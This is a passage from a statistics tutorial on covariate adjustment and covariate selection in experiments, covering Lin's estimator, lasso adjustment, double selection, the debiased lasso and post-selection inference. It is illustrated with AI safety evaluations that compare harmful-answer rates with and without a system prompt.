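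$$y_i = \alpha + \tau D_i + \beta x_i + \gamma D_i(x_i-\bar x) + \text{error}$$

With this interaction term, adjustment cannot reduce precision in large samples.

An example of Lin's shows how a regression that fits the same covariate slope in both arms can go wrong. Suppose the outcome rises by 10 per unit of the covariate in arm A and by 2 in arm B, and arm A's average covariate is one unit below the overall average. If the arms are equal in size, the right correction to the estimated difference is 12. The single-slope regression also gives 12, because it corrects arm A too little and arm B too much by the same amount. If arm A is nine times larger, the right correction is 28, but the single-slope regression gives about 92.

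Lin also simulated an experiment on 1,000 units under conditions chosen to make adjustment look bad, with a covariate that predicts the treatment effect much better than it predicts the outcome. The standard deviations of the three estimates were:

| Share of units in arm A | 75% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.093 | 0.049 | 0.053 | 0.078 | 0.142 |
| One slope | 0.171 | 0.073 | 0.047 | 0.080 | 0.180 |
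| A slope for each arm | 0.081 | 0.050 | 0.047 | 0.059 | 0.099 |

No bias exceeded 0.006. The ordinary regression is fine with two equal arms, which most evaluators can choose. Lin notes that with a single covariate, ordinary adjustment can do worse than no adjustment only if more than three quarters of the units are in one arm or the covariate is more closely related to the intervention's effect than to the outcome.

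These large-sample results seem to hold at modest sample sizes too. Lin reanalysed data on 157 male students from a randomised trial of financial incentives. Adjusting for high-school grades reduced the standard error from 0.158 to 0.146 grade points, with an estimated bias of 0.0002. When Lin re-randomised the same students 250,000 times, assuming no treatment effect, every version of the 95% confidence interval contained the true effect of zero between 94.4% and 95.1% of the time.

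Covariate adjustment does not require linear regression. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) treats Lin's estimator as a special case of a broader approach that also allows nonlinear adjustment.

### The lasso in a randomised experiment

Lin's theory assumes a fixed and fairly small number of covariates. Bloniarz, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Lasso adjustments of treatment effect estimates in randomized experiments*, extend it to the case where the $p$ covariates may outnumber the $n$ units. They run a lasso separately in each arm and use the two sets of coefficients to correct for chance differences in the covariates. They prove that the estimate is approximately normal in large samples and, under conditions like Lin's, no less precise than the plain difference in means. The main condition is sparsity, which requires $s\log p/\sqrt n$ to be close to zero, where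 $s$ is the number of covariates that matter.

Their application is PAC-Man, a British trial of a heart-monitoring catheter in 1,013 intensive-care patients. The 59 recorded covariates become 1,172 columns when interactions are included. By chance, the control group had a somewhat higher predicted risk of death, so the unadjusted comparison probably made the catheter look better than it was.

| Method | Estimated effect (quality-adjusted life years) | 95% interval | Covariates kept (treated, control) |
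|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | −0.13 | −0.69 to 0.43 | none |
| Regression on all 59 | −0.31 | −0.77 to 0.14 | 59, 59 |
| Lasso | −0.33 | −0.77 to 0.12 | 24, 8 |
| Lasso, then ordinary refit | −0.36 | −0.82 to 0.09 | 4, 5 |

Adjustment shortened the interval by about 20%, and the lasso did about as well as the full regression while using far fewer covariates. All four intervals include zero. The sparsity condition looks doubtful, since the paper's rough estimate of $s\log p/\sqrt n$ is 3.55, but simulated experiments based on the trial data still gave intervals that were, if anything, too wide.

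In harder simulations with 250 units and 50 or 500 covariates, the bias was less than a tenth of the standard deviation. The lasso intervals were 26% to 37% shorter than the unadjusted ones and contained the true effect at least 92% of the time, against a nominal 95%. With 1,000 units, nearly all the intervals were conservative. So selecting covariates after randomisation can lower coverage by a few percentage points in small samples, whereas the naive test on confounded data could reject a true hypothesis almost every time. The standard error has to count the selected covariates as estimated parameters. Without that correction, Bloniarz and colleagues found coverage as low as 80%.

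They also warn against the common habit of checking which covariates differ between the arms and adjusting for those, which tends to give tests the wrong size. The better reason to adjust for a covariate is that it predicts the outcome, which an evaluator can usually judge before the experiment.

### The same prompts in both arms

With one covariate and a single slope, the adjusted estimate is

$$\hat\tau = (\bar y_1-\bar y_0) - \hat\beta\,(\bar x_1-\bar x_0)$$

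where the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for the arms with and without the system prompt. A coin flip makes the gap $\bar x_1-\bar x_0$ small. In a paired design the gap is exactly zero for every feature of a prompt, because each prompt appears once in each arm. The estimated effect is therefore the plain difference in means whatever $\hat\beta$ is, and the same holds for 60 covariates or any subset of them. The lasso can choose among a billion billion models in the running example and they all give −5.0 points.

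The standard error can still change. The table below assumes that harm categories account for 20% of the variation between prompts in how often they draw harmful answers, and that the 60 features account for 35%. The ordinary standard error assumes that the 800 answers are unrelated, while the clustered standard error allows for correlation between the two answers to each prompt.

| Covariates in the regression | Estimate | Ordinary SE | p | Clustered SE | p |
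|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5.0 | 2.95 | 0.09 | 2.22 | 0.025 |
| Harm category | −5.0 | 2.76 | 0.07 | 2.22 | 0.025 |
| All 60 features | −5.0 | 2.65 | 0.06 | 2.22 | 0.025 |
| An indicator for each prompt | −5.0 | 2.22 | 0.025 | 2.22 | 0.025 |

The standard error clustered by prompt depends only on the differences $d_i$, which are the same whichever prompt features are in the regression. So choosing prompt features after seeing the results cannot change the p-value either. (Some software applies a small correction for the number of covariates, which would change the last digits.)

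This depends on a linear model in which the features enter only as main effects, and it can fail if the model also includes their interactions with the intervention. Suppose 100 of the 400 prompts involve role play, and the system prompt cuts the harmful rate by 17 percentage points on those and by 1 point on the rest, an average of 5. If the regression includes the role-play flag multiplied by $D$, the coefficient on $D$ is the effect where the flag is zero, which is −1. Coding the flag as 1 for no role play changes the coefficient to −17. The values −1, −17 and −5 are each correct for a different set of prompts, but an analyst who reports the coefficient as "the effect" can choose among them. Lin's regression subtracts the average, $x_i-\bar x$, before multiplying, which returns the coefficient to −5.

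Logistic regression, a popular choice for yes-or-no outcomes, lacks the invariance altogether. For example, suppose the system prompt lowers the harmful rate from 80% to 50% in one group of prompts and from 50% to 20% in another group of the same size. The odds of a harmful answer fall to 0.25 of their former value in each group. When the groups are pooled, the rate falls from 65% to 35%, and the odds fall to 0.29 of their former value. Adding the group to a logistic regression therefore changes the estimated odds ratio from 0.29 to 0.25, even though the groups are perfectly balanced between the arms. The difference in rates is 30 points with or without this adjustment.

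### Searching for the lowest p-value

The lasso selects covariates by how well they predict the outcome. An analyst who tries several sets of covariates and keeps the one with the smallest p-value for the intervention is selecting directly on chance imbalances between the groups. Random assignment protects much less against this kind of selection than against the lasso's.

In *Trusting covariate adjustment*, Coppock (2023) simulates an experiment with 500 units, half of them treated, and a true effect of 0.1. Two recorded covariates together explain half the variance of the outcome. A "p-hacking" analyst runs four regressions, one with the first covariate, one with the second, one with both, and one with both and their product, and reports the one with the lowest p-value.

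| | Bias | Coverage of the 95% interval | Typical error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain difference in means | 0.003 | 96.4% | 0.084 |
| Lowest p-value of four regressions | 0.027 | 91.8% | 0.076 |

The bias is over a quarter of the true effect. The searched estimate is still closer to the truth on average than the difference in means, because each of the four regressions adjusts for something useful. But an analyst who commits to both covariates in advance does better still, so this is a weak argument for searching. In a separate run of the simulation, the estimate using both covariates had negligible bias and a standard deviation of 0.063, against 0.090 for the difference in means.

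A better-known figure comes from Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*. They simulated experiments with 20 people per arm and no effect, gave each person a "gender" by coin flip, and found that flexibility about this one covariate raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 11.7%. They also ran a real experiment in which students who heard the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" turned out to be nearly a year and a half younger than students who heard another song. The p-value was 0.040 after adjusting for the age of each student's father, and 0.33 without the adjustment. (The covariate was not the only liberty they took. They also left out a third song and kept checking the results as the data came in.)

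Most of the excess over 5% in the 11.7% rate comes from looking for a difference between subgroups, not from trying one covariate. The simulated analyst also tested whether the effect differed by gender, and counted a significant interaction as a finding. The tests of the main effect and the interaction are nearly independent, so those two alone bring the rate to almost 10%. Randomisation doesn't prevent this because the analyst is free to choose which chance difference to report.

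*Using independent covariates in experimental designs* (Wang, Sparks and colleagues, 2017) separated the effect of adding a covariate from the effect of adding an interaction. Testing with and without one covariate, and no interaction, gave false-positive rates of 6% to 8%. The rate is higher when the covariate predicts the outcome more closely. If the covariate and outcome have a correlation of $r$, the two test statistics have a correlation of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. This is still 0.8 when $r = 0.6$, so the second test largely repeats the first. Allowing the interaction as well raised the rate above 10%. Trying five covariates one at a time gave 10% with fairly weak covariates and up to 16% with stronger ones.

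Wang and colleagues are less worried than Simmons and colleagues about a researcher deciding late to use a single well-chosen covariate. In one typical setting with 160 participants, testing again with the covariate raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 7% and raised the chance of detecting a real effect by as much as adding 44 participants would have. For an AI evaluator, the extra test is rarely worth the higher false-positive rate, because running a few dozen more prompts usually costs very little.

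Simmons and colleagues recommend reporting the unadjusted result alongside any adjusted one. In a randomised evaluation with separate prompts in each arm, this is an easy and effective check. In a paired evaluation the two estimates should be identical, and if they differ, the regression contains something other than prompt features.

### Covariates measured after the intervention

A covariate that the intervention changes is usually a feature of the model's answer, such as its length. Suppose a system prompt lowers the harmful rate by 5 percentage points and shortens answers by 100 words on average, and that within each arm the harmful rate is 6 points higher for every extra 100 words. Adjusting for length changes the estimated effect from −5 to −5 + 6 = +1 points, so a system prompt that reduces harm appears to increase it slightly. Pairing answers by prompt doesn't prevent this, because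 the two answers to a prompt still differ in length.

Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, explain why the damage goes beyond removing part of the effect. Let $x$ be a variable that the intervention can change, and $u$ something nobody measured, such as how hard a prompt pushes for a dangerous answer. Comparing transcripts with the same $x$ gives

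$$\tau + \gamma\,\big(E[u\mid D=1,x]-E[u\mid D=0,x]\big)$$

where $\gamma$ is the effect of $u$ on the outcome. Randomisation makes $u$ the same on average in the two arms, but not among transcripts that share a value of $x$. The resulting bias can have any size and either sign, and a larger sample doesn't reduce it. Montgomery and colleagues checked 75 experimental papers published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014, and 35 of them had adjusted for, or dropped cases on, a variable of this kind. In nine, the paper's own analysis showed that the treatment affected the variable.

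The obvious mistake in safety evaluations is to exclude refusals. Suppose a model gives 400 answers without a system prompt and 400 with it. Without the prompt, 100 answers are harmful and none are refusals. With it, 80 are harmful and 200 of the 320 harmless answers are refusals. An evaluator who scores only the answers that aren't refusals finds that the harmful rate rises from 25% (100 of 400) to 40% (80 of 200), even though the number of harmful answers falls. The 40% accurately describes the answers that aren't refusals, but it covers a different and harder set of requests than the 25% does. Coppock (2019) discusses the same mistake in a study where election officials answered 70.5% of emails from senders with non-Latino white names and 64.8% of those from senders with Latino names. The study then compared how friendly the replies were, and so compared two different groups of officials.

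Evaluators also sometimes exclude transcripts in which the model's output mentions being tested. This is reasonable, because the model's behaviour there may not reflect its behaviour in use. But if the system prompt affects when these mentions occur, the exclusion can make the system prompt appear to change the rate of harmful answers when it doesn't. Suppose 200 blatant prompts get harmful answers 10% of the time and 200 subtle ones get them 40% of the time, with or without the system prompt. The output mentions being tested in 100 of the blatant cases without the system prompt, and in 100 of the subtle cases with it. If these mentions are unrelated to harmfulness among prompts of the same kind, the expected rate of harmful answers in the remaining transcripts is 30% without the system prompt and 20% with it.

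| | Blatant prompts kept | Subtle prompts kept | Harmful answers among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without system prompt | 100 | 200 | 90 of 300 (30%) |
| With system prompt | 200 | 100 | 60 of 300 (20%) |

A useless system prompt now appears to cut harmful answers by 10 points. The evaluator excluded a quarter of the transcripts in each arm, so comparing exclusion rates would not have revealed the problem. In survey experiments, researchers often drop people who fail a question about what they have just read. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) prove in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* that this can bias the result even when failure rates are equal, because different kinds of people may fail in each arm.

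They also derive worst-case limits for the effect among subjects who would pass in every arm. If we treat the two arms in the table as separate samples, their method puts the effect anywhere from −45 to +30 points. Pairing narrows this range a great deal, because the evaluator can see which 200 prompts survived in both conditions. The harmful rate among those prompts is 25% in each condition, so the spurious effect disappears. Dropping a prompt from both arms is therefore much better than dropping single transcripts, although the result then holds only for prompts that drew no such remark in either arm. It also doesn't fully solve the problem, because models sample their answers, and a prompt that draws the remark in one run may not draw it in the next.

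The safest main result uses every transcript. If the evaluator wants to exclude prompts that look like tests, Aronow and colleagues point to the right method, which is to apply the check before the treatment. Here the evaluator would run each prompt an extra time without the system prompt, and use that run only to decide which prompts to remove from both arms. In research on people, asking questions before the treatment can change how they respond to it, a problem that Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) analyse in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*. A language model that starts each conversation afresh has no memory of the earlier run, so the evaluator can run the check first without causing this problem.

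### Comparisons that nobody randomised

Running the same 400 prompts through two released models pairs the results by prompt, so prompt features can't bias the measured difference between those models. Attributing that difference to one thing, such as a new stage of safety training, is harder because the models will also differ in size, training data and much else, and the safety training wasn't randomly assigned. An evaluator who compares a dozen models and adjusts for their characteristics is running an observational regression with 12 observations. Choosing those characteristics by lasso or stepwise selection exposes the test to all the errors that confounding causes.

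Deployment data from before and after a change have a similar weakness. Suppose an output filter that does nothing goes live as the school holidays begin, and the share of risky conversations falls from 50% to 30%. If the rate of harmful answers is 8 points higher in risky conversations than in others, the overall rate drops by 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 points. With 100,000 conversations in each period, the standard error is about 0.18 points, so the drop is about nine standard errors and the filter appears to work. With that much data, any sensible selection rule would keep a risk flag if the log contained one. But the log may not record what changed, and no regression can separate the filter's effect from that of another change on the same day, such as an update to the judge.

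Operators can avoid this by switching the filter on for a random half of users. The protection depends on how many units they randomise, which may be far fewer than the number of conversations. If they flip a coin each morning for two weeks to decide whether the filter runs that day, they have 14 units, and one arm could easily end up with most of the weekend days.

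## Selecting covariates and still getting a valid test

Suppose the evaluator has only the log of 400 conversations in which operators chose when to switch the system prompt on, and the log records 60 features of each conversation, including the risk flag. Several procedures can give a valid test, but they all assume that the log records everything that influenced both the operators' choice and the harmfulness of the answers. They also need conversations of each kind both with and without the system prompt. If operators had switched it on for every risky conversation and no others, no regression could separate the effect of the system prompt from the effect of risk.

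### Keeping every covariate

An analyst who puts all 60 features into the regression has selected nothing, so the usual test keeps its size. The standard error grows, but most of the growth would occur with any method that removes the confounding. Adding the risk flag raises the standard error from 4 points to 5.6, because the regression can no longer use the differences between risky and other conversations. If the other 59 features are useless, including them multiplies the standard error by about $1/\sqrt{1-p/n}$, where $p$ is the number of covariates, and brings it to 6.1 points. Perfect selection would remove only that last half point, about the same reduction as adding roughly 70 conversations.

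Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2023), in *The Fragility of Sparsity*, use this calculation to argue that researchers use the lasso too readily. They surveyed the 50 most cited empirical papers that cite lasso-based methods for estimating effects. Only one paper had more covariates than observations, and 62% had fewer than one covariate for every five observations. With one covariate for every five observations, the best possible selection would cut the standard error by 11% if the noise has constant variance, and by 15% in a somewhat less favourable case.

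The full regression does need a standard error that allows for many covariates. With 60 covariates it fits some of the noise, so the squared residuals average only 85% of the true noise variance. The simplest robust standard error is then about 8% too small, and a nominal 5% test gives a false positive about 7% of the time. With 200 covariates it would do so about 17% of the time. Cattaneo, Jansson and Newey developed standard errors that correct for this. Wüthrich and Zhu (2019), in *Omitted variable bias of Lasso-based inference methods*, simulated ordinary regression with these standard errors and found no bias and a false positive rate very close to nominal. The intervals were somewhat wider than those from lasso-based methods.

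### Double selection

When there are too many covariates to keep them all, the analyst has to select. Belloni and colleagues designed double selection for this situation. It has three steps:

1. Run a lasso of the intervention on all the covariates and note which ones it keeps.
2. Run a lasso of the outcome on all the covariates, leaving the intervention out, and note which ones it keeps.
3. Run an ordinary regression of the outcome on the intervention and every covariate that either lasso kept, and test the intervention's coefficient in the usual way.

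The analyst can add other covariates by hand in the third step, as long as they don't greatly outnumber the selected ones.

The second lasso minimises

$$\sum_i (y_i - x_i^\top\beta)^2 + \lambda\sum_j \hat l_j|\beta_j|, \qquad \lambda = 2c\sqrt n\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{\gamma}{2p}\right)$$

and the first does the same with $D_i$ in place of $y_i$. The loading $\hat l_j$ estimates the square root of the average of $x_{ij}^2\varepsilon_i^2$, which adjusts the penalty for the scale of each covariate and for uneven noise. Since the noise $\varepsilon_i$ is unknown, the analyst runs the lasso, computes the residuals, updates the loadings and repeats. Belloni and colleagues recommend $c = 1.1$ and $\gamma = 0.05$.

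$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a cutoff on the standard normal curve. With 60 covariates the cutoff is 3.34, and 60 pure-noise t-statistics would all stay below it about 95% of the time. The factor $c$ raises the cutoff by 10%, so in the simplest case each lasso keeps a covariate only if its estimated coefficient is at least 3.7 standard errors from zero.

The risk flag would usually fail this test in the outcome lasso. With the intervention left out of that lasso, the standard error of the flag's 8-point effect is about 4 points, so the typical t-statistic is about 2. But the flag strongly predicts the operators' choice (85% against 15%), so its t-statistic in the intervention lasso is about 20. The flag therefore stays in the final regression, and the test of the intervention's effect keeps its nominal size.

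### Why two selections work better than one

In the earlier model with one covariate, leaving out $x$ biases the estimate by $\rho\beta$, against a standard error of $1/\sqrt n$. Selecting on the outcome alone keeps $\beta$ small when $x$ is left out, but $\rho$ can still be 0.7 or 0.9, so the worst-case bias does not shrink relative to the standard error as $n$ grows. Double selection usually omits $x$ only if $\rho$ and $\beta$ are both below about $3.7/\sqrt n$. The bias is then at most about $13.5/n$, or $13.5/\sqrt n$ standard errors. With 400 conversations that is 0.67 standard errors, enough to raise the false rejection rate to about 10%. With 10,000 it is 0.13, and the rate is 5.2%.

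With several covariates, the omissions can add up. Let $s$ again be the number of covariates that matter. Belloni and colleagues show that the part of the intervention that the selected covariates fail to capture has a typical size of order $\sqrt{s\log p/n}$, and so does the corresponding part of the outcome. Relative to the standard error, the bias is at most of order

$$\sqrt n\times\sqrt{\frac{s\log p}{n}}\times\sqrt{\frac{s\log p}{n}} = \frac{s\log p}{\sqrt n}$$

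The bias vanishes in large samples only if this goes to zero, which requires $s^2\log^2 p$ to be small relative to $n$ (strictly, the logarithm is of $p$ or $n$, whichever is larger). The same sparsity condition applies to the lasso in a randomised experiment. Here it means that a few covariates must account for nearly all the confounding, and their number must be well below the square root of the sample size.

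| Observations $n$ | Candidates $p$ | Covariates that matter $s$ | $s\log p/\sqrt n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 60 | 2 | 0.41 |
| 400 | 60 | 5 | 1.02 |
| 10,000 | 60 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 5 | 0.41 |
| 576 | 251 | 10 | 2.30 |

The theory gives no threshold for how close to zero is close enough, and the analyst doesn't know $s$. Having more candidates does little harm, because $p$ enters through its logarithm, but having more covariates that matter does a lot of harm.

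The other covariates may have small effects, provided that together they explain very little. Belloni and colleagues say their results don't cover models with many small coefficients. As a partial remedy, they tried adding one more candidate covariate, a prediction of the intervention from ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without setting any to zero. In the hardest setting of their Design 3, which includes many small coefficients, this lowered the false rejection rate from 8.6% to 5.7%. It also raised the typical error of the estimate from 0.117 to 0.153, and the error roughly doubled where the covariates explained little of the intervention.

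Any selection method can replace the lasso if the part it misses in each equation is smaller than $n^{-1/4}$, since two such errors multiply to less than $n^{-1/2}$, the order of the standard error. *Estimation and Inference of Treatment Effects with L2-Boosting in High-Dimensional Settings* (Luo and Spindler, 2017) uses boosting, which starts with no covariates, repeatedly adds a little of whichever one best explains the current residuals, and stops early to avoid fitting noise. In the paper's simulation with a single covariate, selecting on the outcome alone gave badly biased estimates, while double selection was nearly unbiased.

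### The debiased lasso and double machine learning

The debiased lasso, which three groups of statisticians published in 2014, avoids a final decision about which covariates stay. The analyst runs one lasso of the outcome on the intervention and all the covariates, giving shrunken estimates $\tilde\tau$ and $\tilde\beta$. A second lasso predicts the intervention from the covariates and leaves residuals $z_i$. The corrected estimate is

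$$\hat\tau = \tilde\tau + \frac{\sum_i z_i\,(y_i-\tilde\tau D_i - x_i^\top\tilde\beta)}{\sum_i z_i D_i}$$

The added term restores the part of the effect that shrinkage left in the residuals. It uses $z_i$ instead of $D_i$ because $z_i$ is almost uncorrelated with every covariate, so mistakes in $\tilde\beta$ have little influence. The remaining error is again a product, of the leftover correlation between $z_i$ and the covariates and the mistakes in $\tilde\beta$.

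Double machine learning, which Chernozhukov and colleagues published in 2018, extends the idea to other prediction methods, such as random forests and neural networks. The analyst predicts two things from the covariates. One is the outcome, $\ell(x)$, averaged over conversations with and without the system prompt. The other is the probability $m(x)$ that operators switch it on. Each conversation then contributes a score:

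$$\psi_i(\tau) = \big[\,y_i-\ell(x_i)-\tau\,(D_i-m(x_i))\,\big]\,\big[\,D_i-m(x_i)\,\big]$$

The estimate is the $\tau$ that makes the scores sum to zero:

$$\hat\tau = \frac{\sum_i (D_i-\hat m(x_i))\,(y_i-\hat\ell(x_i))}{\sum_i (D_i-\hat m(x_i))^2}$$

This regresses the unexpected part of the outcome on the unexpected part of the intervention. If risk alone determines $m(x)$, a risky conversation has $D_i - m(x_i) = 0.15$ with the system prompt and −0.85 without it. If the effect varies, the estimate gives most weight to the kinds of conversation where the operators' choice was hardest to predict.

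Statisticians call this score orthogonal because small errors in the two predictions barely change its average. Suppose the predictions are off by $\delta_\ell$ and $\delta_m$. At the true $\tau$, the average score should be zero. It is instead

$$E\big[\,\delta_m(\delta_\ell-\tau\,\delta_m)\,\big]$$

where each term multiplies two errors together. If the analyst models only the outcome, the corresponding expression contains a single error multiplied by $m(x)$. On a scale where both variables have variance one and $n$ is 400, the standard error is about 0.05. Two errors of 0.1 multiply to 0.01, a fifth of a standard error, while a single error of 0.1 could shift the estimate by as much as two.

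The calculation assumes that the prediction errors are unrelated to the noise in the same data, and a flexible method can easily violate this assumption by memorising the outcomes it trained on. Cross-fitting prevents this by computing each conversation's residuals with models that were not trained on it. The analyst divides the conversations into, say, five parts, fits both predictions on four of them, computes the residuals in the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been left out once. All 400 conversations still contribute to the final estimate.

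Cross-fitting also relaxes the sparsity condition. Kolesár and colleagues note that the outcome can then depend on more covariates if the intervention depends on correspondingly fewer. Roughly, the product of these two numbers of covariates replaces $s^2$ in the condition. This could help with deployment logs, because operators often follow simple rules when deciding whether to apply an intervention. If a rule uses 2 features and harmful answers depend on 20, cross-fitting needs $2 \times 20 = 40$ to be small relative to $n/\log^2 p$, whereas ordinary double selection needs $20^2 = 400$ to be small relative to it.

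If sparsity holds, double selection, the debiased lasso and the lasso version of double machine learning give practically the same estimate and standard error in large samples.

### Abortion and crime with 251 candidate controls

Belloni and colleagues applied double selection to a 2001 study in which Donohue and Levitt argued that legal abortion had reduced crime in the United States some 15 to 25 years later. Abortion rates did not vary randomly across states, so Donohue and Levitt adjusted for eight characteristics, including police numbers, prisoners and income, as well as for state and year.

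The reanalysis uses annual changes in 48 states over 12 years, or 576 observations. It expands the eight controls to 251 by adding squares, interactions, trends and each state's starting conditions. The table gives the estimated effect of the abortion rate on the logarithm of each crime rate, with standard errors in brackets.

| Controls | Violent crime | Property crime | Murder |
|---|---|---|---|
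| The original eight | −0.152 (0.034) | −0.108 (0.022) | −0.204 (0.068) |
| All 251 | 0.294 (0.472) | −0.068 (0.157) | 0.321 (1.109) |
| Double selection | −0.087 (0.181) | −0.094 (0.051) | 0.006 (0.280) |

With the original controls, the estimate for violent crime is 4.5 standard errors from zero. After double selection it is half a standard error from zero, with a 95% interval from −0.44 to 0.27. That interval includes both zero and the original estimate, so abortion may still have had an effect, but these data can't distinguish it from the effects of other differences between states that started with high and low abortion rates. Foote and Goetz had raised a similar concern in 2008 without using the lasso.

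For violent crime, the lasso on the abortion rate kept ten covariates and the lasso on the crime rate kept one. Selecting on the outcome alone would have missed ten of the eleven. The selected covariates explained 94% of the variation in the abortion rate and 4% of the variation in violent crime. In the simulations, the naive test did worst on this kind of data. Adding the original eight controls by hand changed the estimate to −0.044 and left the standard error almost the same.

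### When both selections miss the same covariates

Double selection fails if both lassos miss a covariate that matters. Wüthrich and Zhu show that this can happen systematically, even with large samples and very few relevant covariates. Their main example has 500 observations and 200 covariates, 5 of which matter, each with a coefficient of one in both equations. The true effect of the intervention is zero. The simulations differ only in how much the covariates vary.

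When the covariates have a standard deviation of 0.5, the lassos select all five and the estimate is unbiased. At 0.15, they almost always select none. Omitting all five shifts the estimate by about 0.10, or 2.3 standard errors, so a nominal 5% test would reject a true null hypothesis about 60% of the time. At 0.05, the lassos also select none, but the covariates matter so little that omitting them causes little bias. The one-covariate example followed the same pattern.

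In larger samples, the same problem arises with weaker covariates. With 10,000 observations and 4,000 candidate covariates, of which five matter, the lassos select all five at a standard deviation of 0.15 but none at 0.05. For covariates of about that strength, Wüthrich and Zhu prove that the bias is at least 0.52 standard errors. The omitted-variable formula gives a bias of about 1.2 standard errors, which would make the false rejection rate about 23%.

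Rescaling the covariates doesn't help, because selection depends on the coefficient multiplied by the standard deviation. Rare features have small standard deviations, so the lasso can easily miss them. Suppose 8 of the 400 logged conversations contain an encoded request, all 8 had the system prompt on, and encoded requests draw harmful answers 40 percentage points more often. The t-statistics are about 2.8 in the outcome lasso and 2.9 in the intervention lasso, both short of 3.7, so neither lasso selects the feature. Leaving it out makes the system prompt look 1.6 points more harmful than it is, or 0.4 standard errors. An analyst who knows that encoded requests are dangerous can add the feature by hand.

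Changing the penalty is a less dependable fix. With 200 observations and the recommended penalty, Wüthrich and Zhu found biases of up to twice the standard deviation of the estimate. Increasing the penalty by 50% raised the largest bias to more than four times the standard deviation. Halving the recommended penalty nearly removed the bias when the true effect was zero but introduced bias when the effect wasn't zero. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation, which picks the value that best predicts held-out data, had the same weakness.

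Wüthrich and Zhu also tested double selection on real data about 401(k) pension plans, with 9,915 households and 167 covariates. Without covariates, eligibility for a plan appears to raise wealth by $35,670. Double selection gives $6,624 and ordinary regression on all the covariates gives $6,752, with nearly identical standard errors. But in subsamples of 400 to 1,600 households, double selection could be badly biased relative to the full-sample estimate, and the size of the bias depended heavily on the penalty.

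They call these results a warning rather than a criticism, and have no doubt that double selection improves on selecting covariates using the outcome alone. The large-sample theorems remain correct, but they describe what happens as $s\log p/\sqrt n$ approaches zero, and in a real dataset that quantity may be far from zero. They advise checking whether the estimate changes when the penalty is larger than recommended, adding covariates that prior knowledge suggests, and considering ordinary regression whenever $p$ is below $n$.

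### When the coding of covariates changes the result

Suppose the evaluator codes the 20 harm categories as indicator variables. Regression needs one category as the baseline, and the other 19 coefficients measure differences from it. The choice of baseline doesn't affect $\hat\tau$ in ordinary regression, but it can matter a great deal with the lasso. If self-harm prompts differ from the other 19 categories, which are all alike, the coefficients are sparse with fraud as the baseline because only the self-harm coefficient is nonzero. With self-harm as the baseline, all 19 coefficients are nonzero.

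Sometimes no choice of baseline makes the coefficients sparse. If the evaluator sorts prompts into ten length bands and only the five longest raise the risk, all by the same amount, every baseline leaves five nonzero coefficients, whereas a single indicator for "long" would leave one. Kolesár and colleagues prove for several such families of codings that a randomly chosen coding is increasingly unlikely to give sparse coefficients as the number of covariates grows.

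They measured the practical effect by recoding the covariates in published studies. One study, a later version of the abortion analysis with 294 controls, had redundant columns, and there were about three trillion ways to choose which to drop. Ordinary regression gives the same answer for all of them. In a random sample of these choices, the double-selection estimate for violent crime ranged from −0.216 to −0.109; the original estimate was −0.160, with a standard error of 0.112. For property crime, the estimates ranged from −0.137, three standard errors from zero, to −0.054, just over one standard error from zero, so the choice determined whether the result was significant. Varying the point at which covariates were centred before squaring gave violent-crime estimates from −0.239 to 0.107.

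A study of Black workers' move into semi-skilled jobs after the Second World War selected covariates with t-tests instead of the lasso. Its estimate ranged from 0.242 to 0.657 depending on the coding, and the original standard error was 0.167. Recoding mattered least in a study of moral values and voting, where changing the baseline categories moved the estimates by a third to a half of a standard error. That study is probably the closest match to an evaluation with a list of harm categories.

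Defenders of these methods can reply that some variants of the lasso, such as the group lasso, don't depend on the choice of baseline. Kolesár and colleagues accept this but doubt that such variants extend easily to designs with interactions and redundant columns. An analyst could also try every plausible coding and report an interval wide enough to cover all the results, though this is valid only if at least one of the codings is sparse. Defenders can also point out that when covariates outnumber observations, ordinary regression is impossible, so the analyst has to assume something. Kolesár and colleagues agree, and want the analyst to argue from subject knowledge that the chosen coding is sparse. They couldn't tell from the text which coding was used in 76% of the papers they surveyed.

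With fewer covariates than observations, the analyst can test the assumption. If sparsity holds and the noise is even, the difference between the ordinary and double-selection estimates has a standard error of about

$$SE_{\text{double}}\times\sqrt{\frac{1}{1-p/n}-1}$$

For 60 covariates and 400 conversations, this is 0.42 times the double-selection standard error, or 2.4 points. A gap of more than 4.6 points would be evidence against sparsity. Such a gap counts against double selection, because ordinary regression doesn't assume sparsity, although researchers often present agreement between the two as a robustness check on ordinary regression. Kolesár and colleagues ran this test and a second one, based on residuals, on seven outcomes from the three studies. At least one test rejected sparsity for six of the seven outcomes, and for five they found no coding under which sparsity was plausible.

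An implausibly large gain in precision is another warning sign. In the 294-control analysis, the standard error for violent crime fell from 0.755 with ordinary regression to 0.112 with double selection, a drop of 85%. If the noise had the same variance for every observation, the formula would allow a drop of at most about 30%. Unequal variance and correlation within states could explain some of the excess, but so could omitting covariates that predict the abortion rate.

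### PoSI and the question of which coefficient

PoSI (short for post-selection inference), a method Berk and colleagues published in 2013, lets the analyst choose covariates in any way, including by looking at plots or rerunning regressions until one looks right. To allow this, it uses a stricter significance threshold. Kuchibhotla and colleagues classify it as simultaneous inference because its intervals are valid at once for all the regressions the analyst might have chosen.

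Let $M$ be a set of variables and $\beta_{j\cdot M}$ the coefficient on variable $j$ that a regression on $M$ would give with unlimited data. PoSI finds the constant $K$ for which

$$\Pr\left(\max_{M,\;j\in M}\frac{|\hat\beta_{j\cdot M}-\beta_{j\cdot M}|}{SE_{j\cdot M}}\le K\right)= 0.95$$

and reports each estimate plus or minus $K$ standard errors. If all the intervals hold together with 95% probability, the one the analyst picked holds with at least that probability. The analyst must fix the list of candidate variables before seeing the results.

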